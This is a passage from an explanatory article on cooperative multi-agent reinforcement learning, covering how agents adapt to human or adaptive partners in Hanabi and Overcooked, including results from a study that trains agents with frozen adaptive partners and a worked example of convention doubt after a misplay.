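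These agents adapt by making small changes to their networks after many games, and their original training did not reward fast adaptation. Zand and colleagues' agent needed only a few games because it already had complete policies to choose from. An agent can therefore adapt slowly to almost any partner, and more quickly if the partner resembles one it has prepared for.

Nekoei and colleagues kept every partner fixed, which makes the task easier. A person would change a lot over thousands of games, so the agent would be learning habits they had already dropped.

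### When both partners adapt

Two partners who both adapt can still fail to coordinate. Suppose Alice follows the *Referential Sieve* convention and Bob follows the *Card Notes* convention. After a failed play, each works out which convention the other was using and switches to it, so they have swapped conventions and still don't match. If each switches with probability 1/2, they match half the time. If Bob always switches and Alice never does, they match after the first failed play.

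In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. Five existing kinds of adaptive agent succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners who were adapting too. The paper cites a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. The paper's solution is to train partners to adapt to fixed policies, then freeze those partners and train the final agent with them.

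With this training, the same five kinds of agent succeeded 68% to 92% of the time. The partners had learned to wait for the other cook to choose a recipe. The final agent learned to choose first and did so in about 80% of episodes. The agents trained only with fixed partners chose first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and both cooks often waited.

When partners could make only some of the recipes, the agent learned to test its partner by picking up one ingredient, holding it and watching the partner's response. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent changed recipe 61% of the time. Even then it succeeded in only 21% of those episodes, and it never succeeded when it didn't change. A wrong first guess usually led to failure here too, although picking up an unwanted ingredient is a much smaller setback than losing a life in Hanabi.

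Twenty-five people then played with the final agent and with the strongest earlier agent. They delivered the dish in 80% of episodes with the final agent and 52% with the earlier one. Within a round, their success rate also rose from episode to episode with the final agent but stayed flat with the earlier one.

Some partners in these tests change during play, but in response to the agent, not by accident. The simulated test partners also learned the same way as the training partners, from different random seeds. Three visible recipes are far easier to tell apart than Hanabi conventions, and Biswas and colleagues leave for future work tasks where a person has private information.

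### How caution changes the agent's own signals

When Bob stops playing hinted cards, Alice may start to doubt him too. If she shares his convention and slipped only once, she now sees him ignore a clear request to play. Suppose she was 90% sure that he follows the convention, and she expects a partner who follows it to ignore such a hint 5% of the time and one who doesn't to ignore it half the time. After one ignored hint, she is only 47% sure, so her single slip has made both players doubt a convention they share.

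Alice's doubt can then reinforce Bob's. If she starts giving purely literal hints, Bob will see more hinted cards that aren't playable and take this as further evidence that she never followed the convention. If the team also treats *not* playing a hinted card as a signal, Alice might act on a message that Bob never meant to send.

Caution also reduces what Bob can learn. If he leaves a hinted card alone, he doesn't find out whether the hint was good until another hint or a discard reveals the card. He could take the risk early in the game, when the team has three lives and few points to lose, but in the worked example, doing so after the first misplay would lose 0.87 points on average. The risk would be worth taking only if what he learned gained the team more than that over the rest of the game.

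Bob can limit the confusion by being cautious only about Alice's hints. If he keeps following the convention in his own hints, she continues to see a partner who knows it, and he can gather evidence from her responses without losing lives. To test whether this works, researchers could pair two agents that infer each other's types, make one give a single false hint, and count the turns until both act on each other's hints again.
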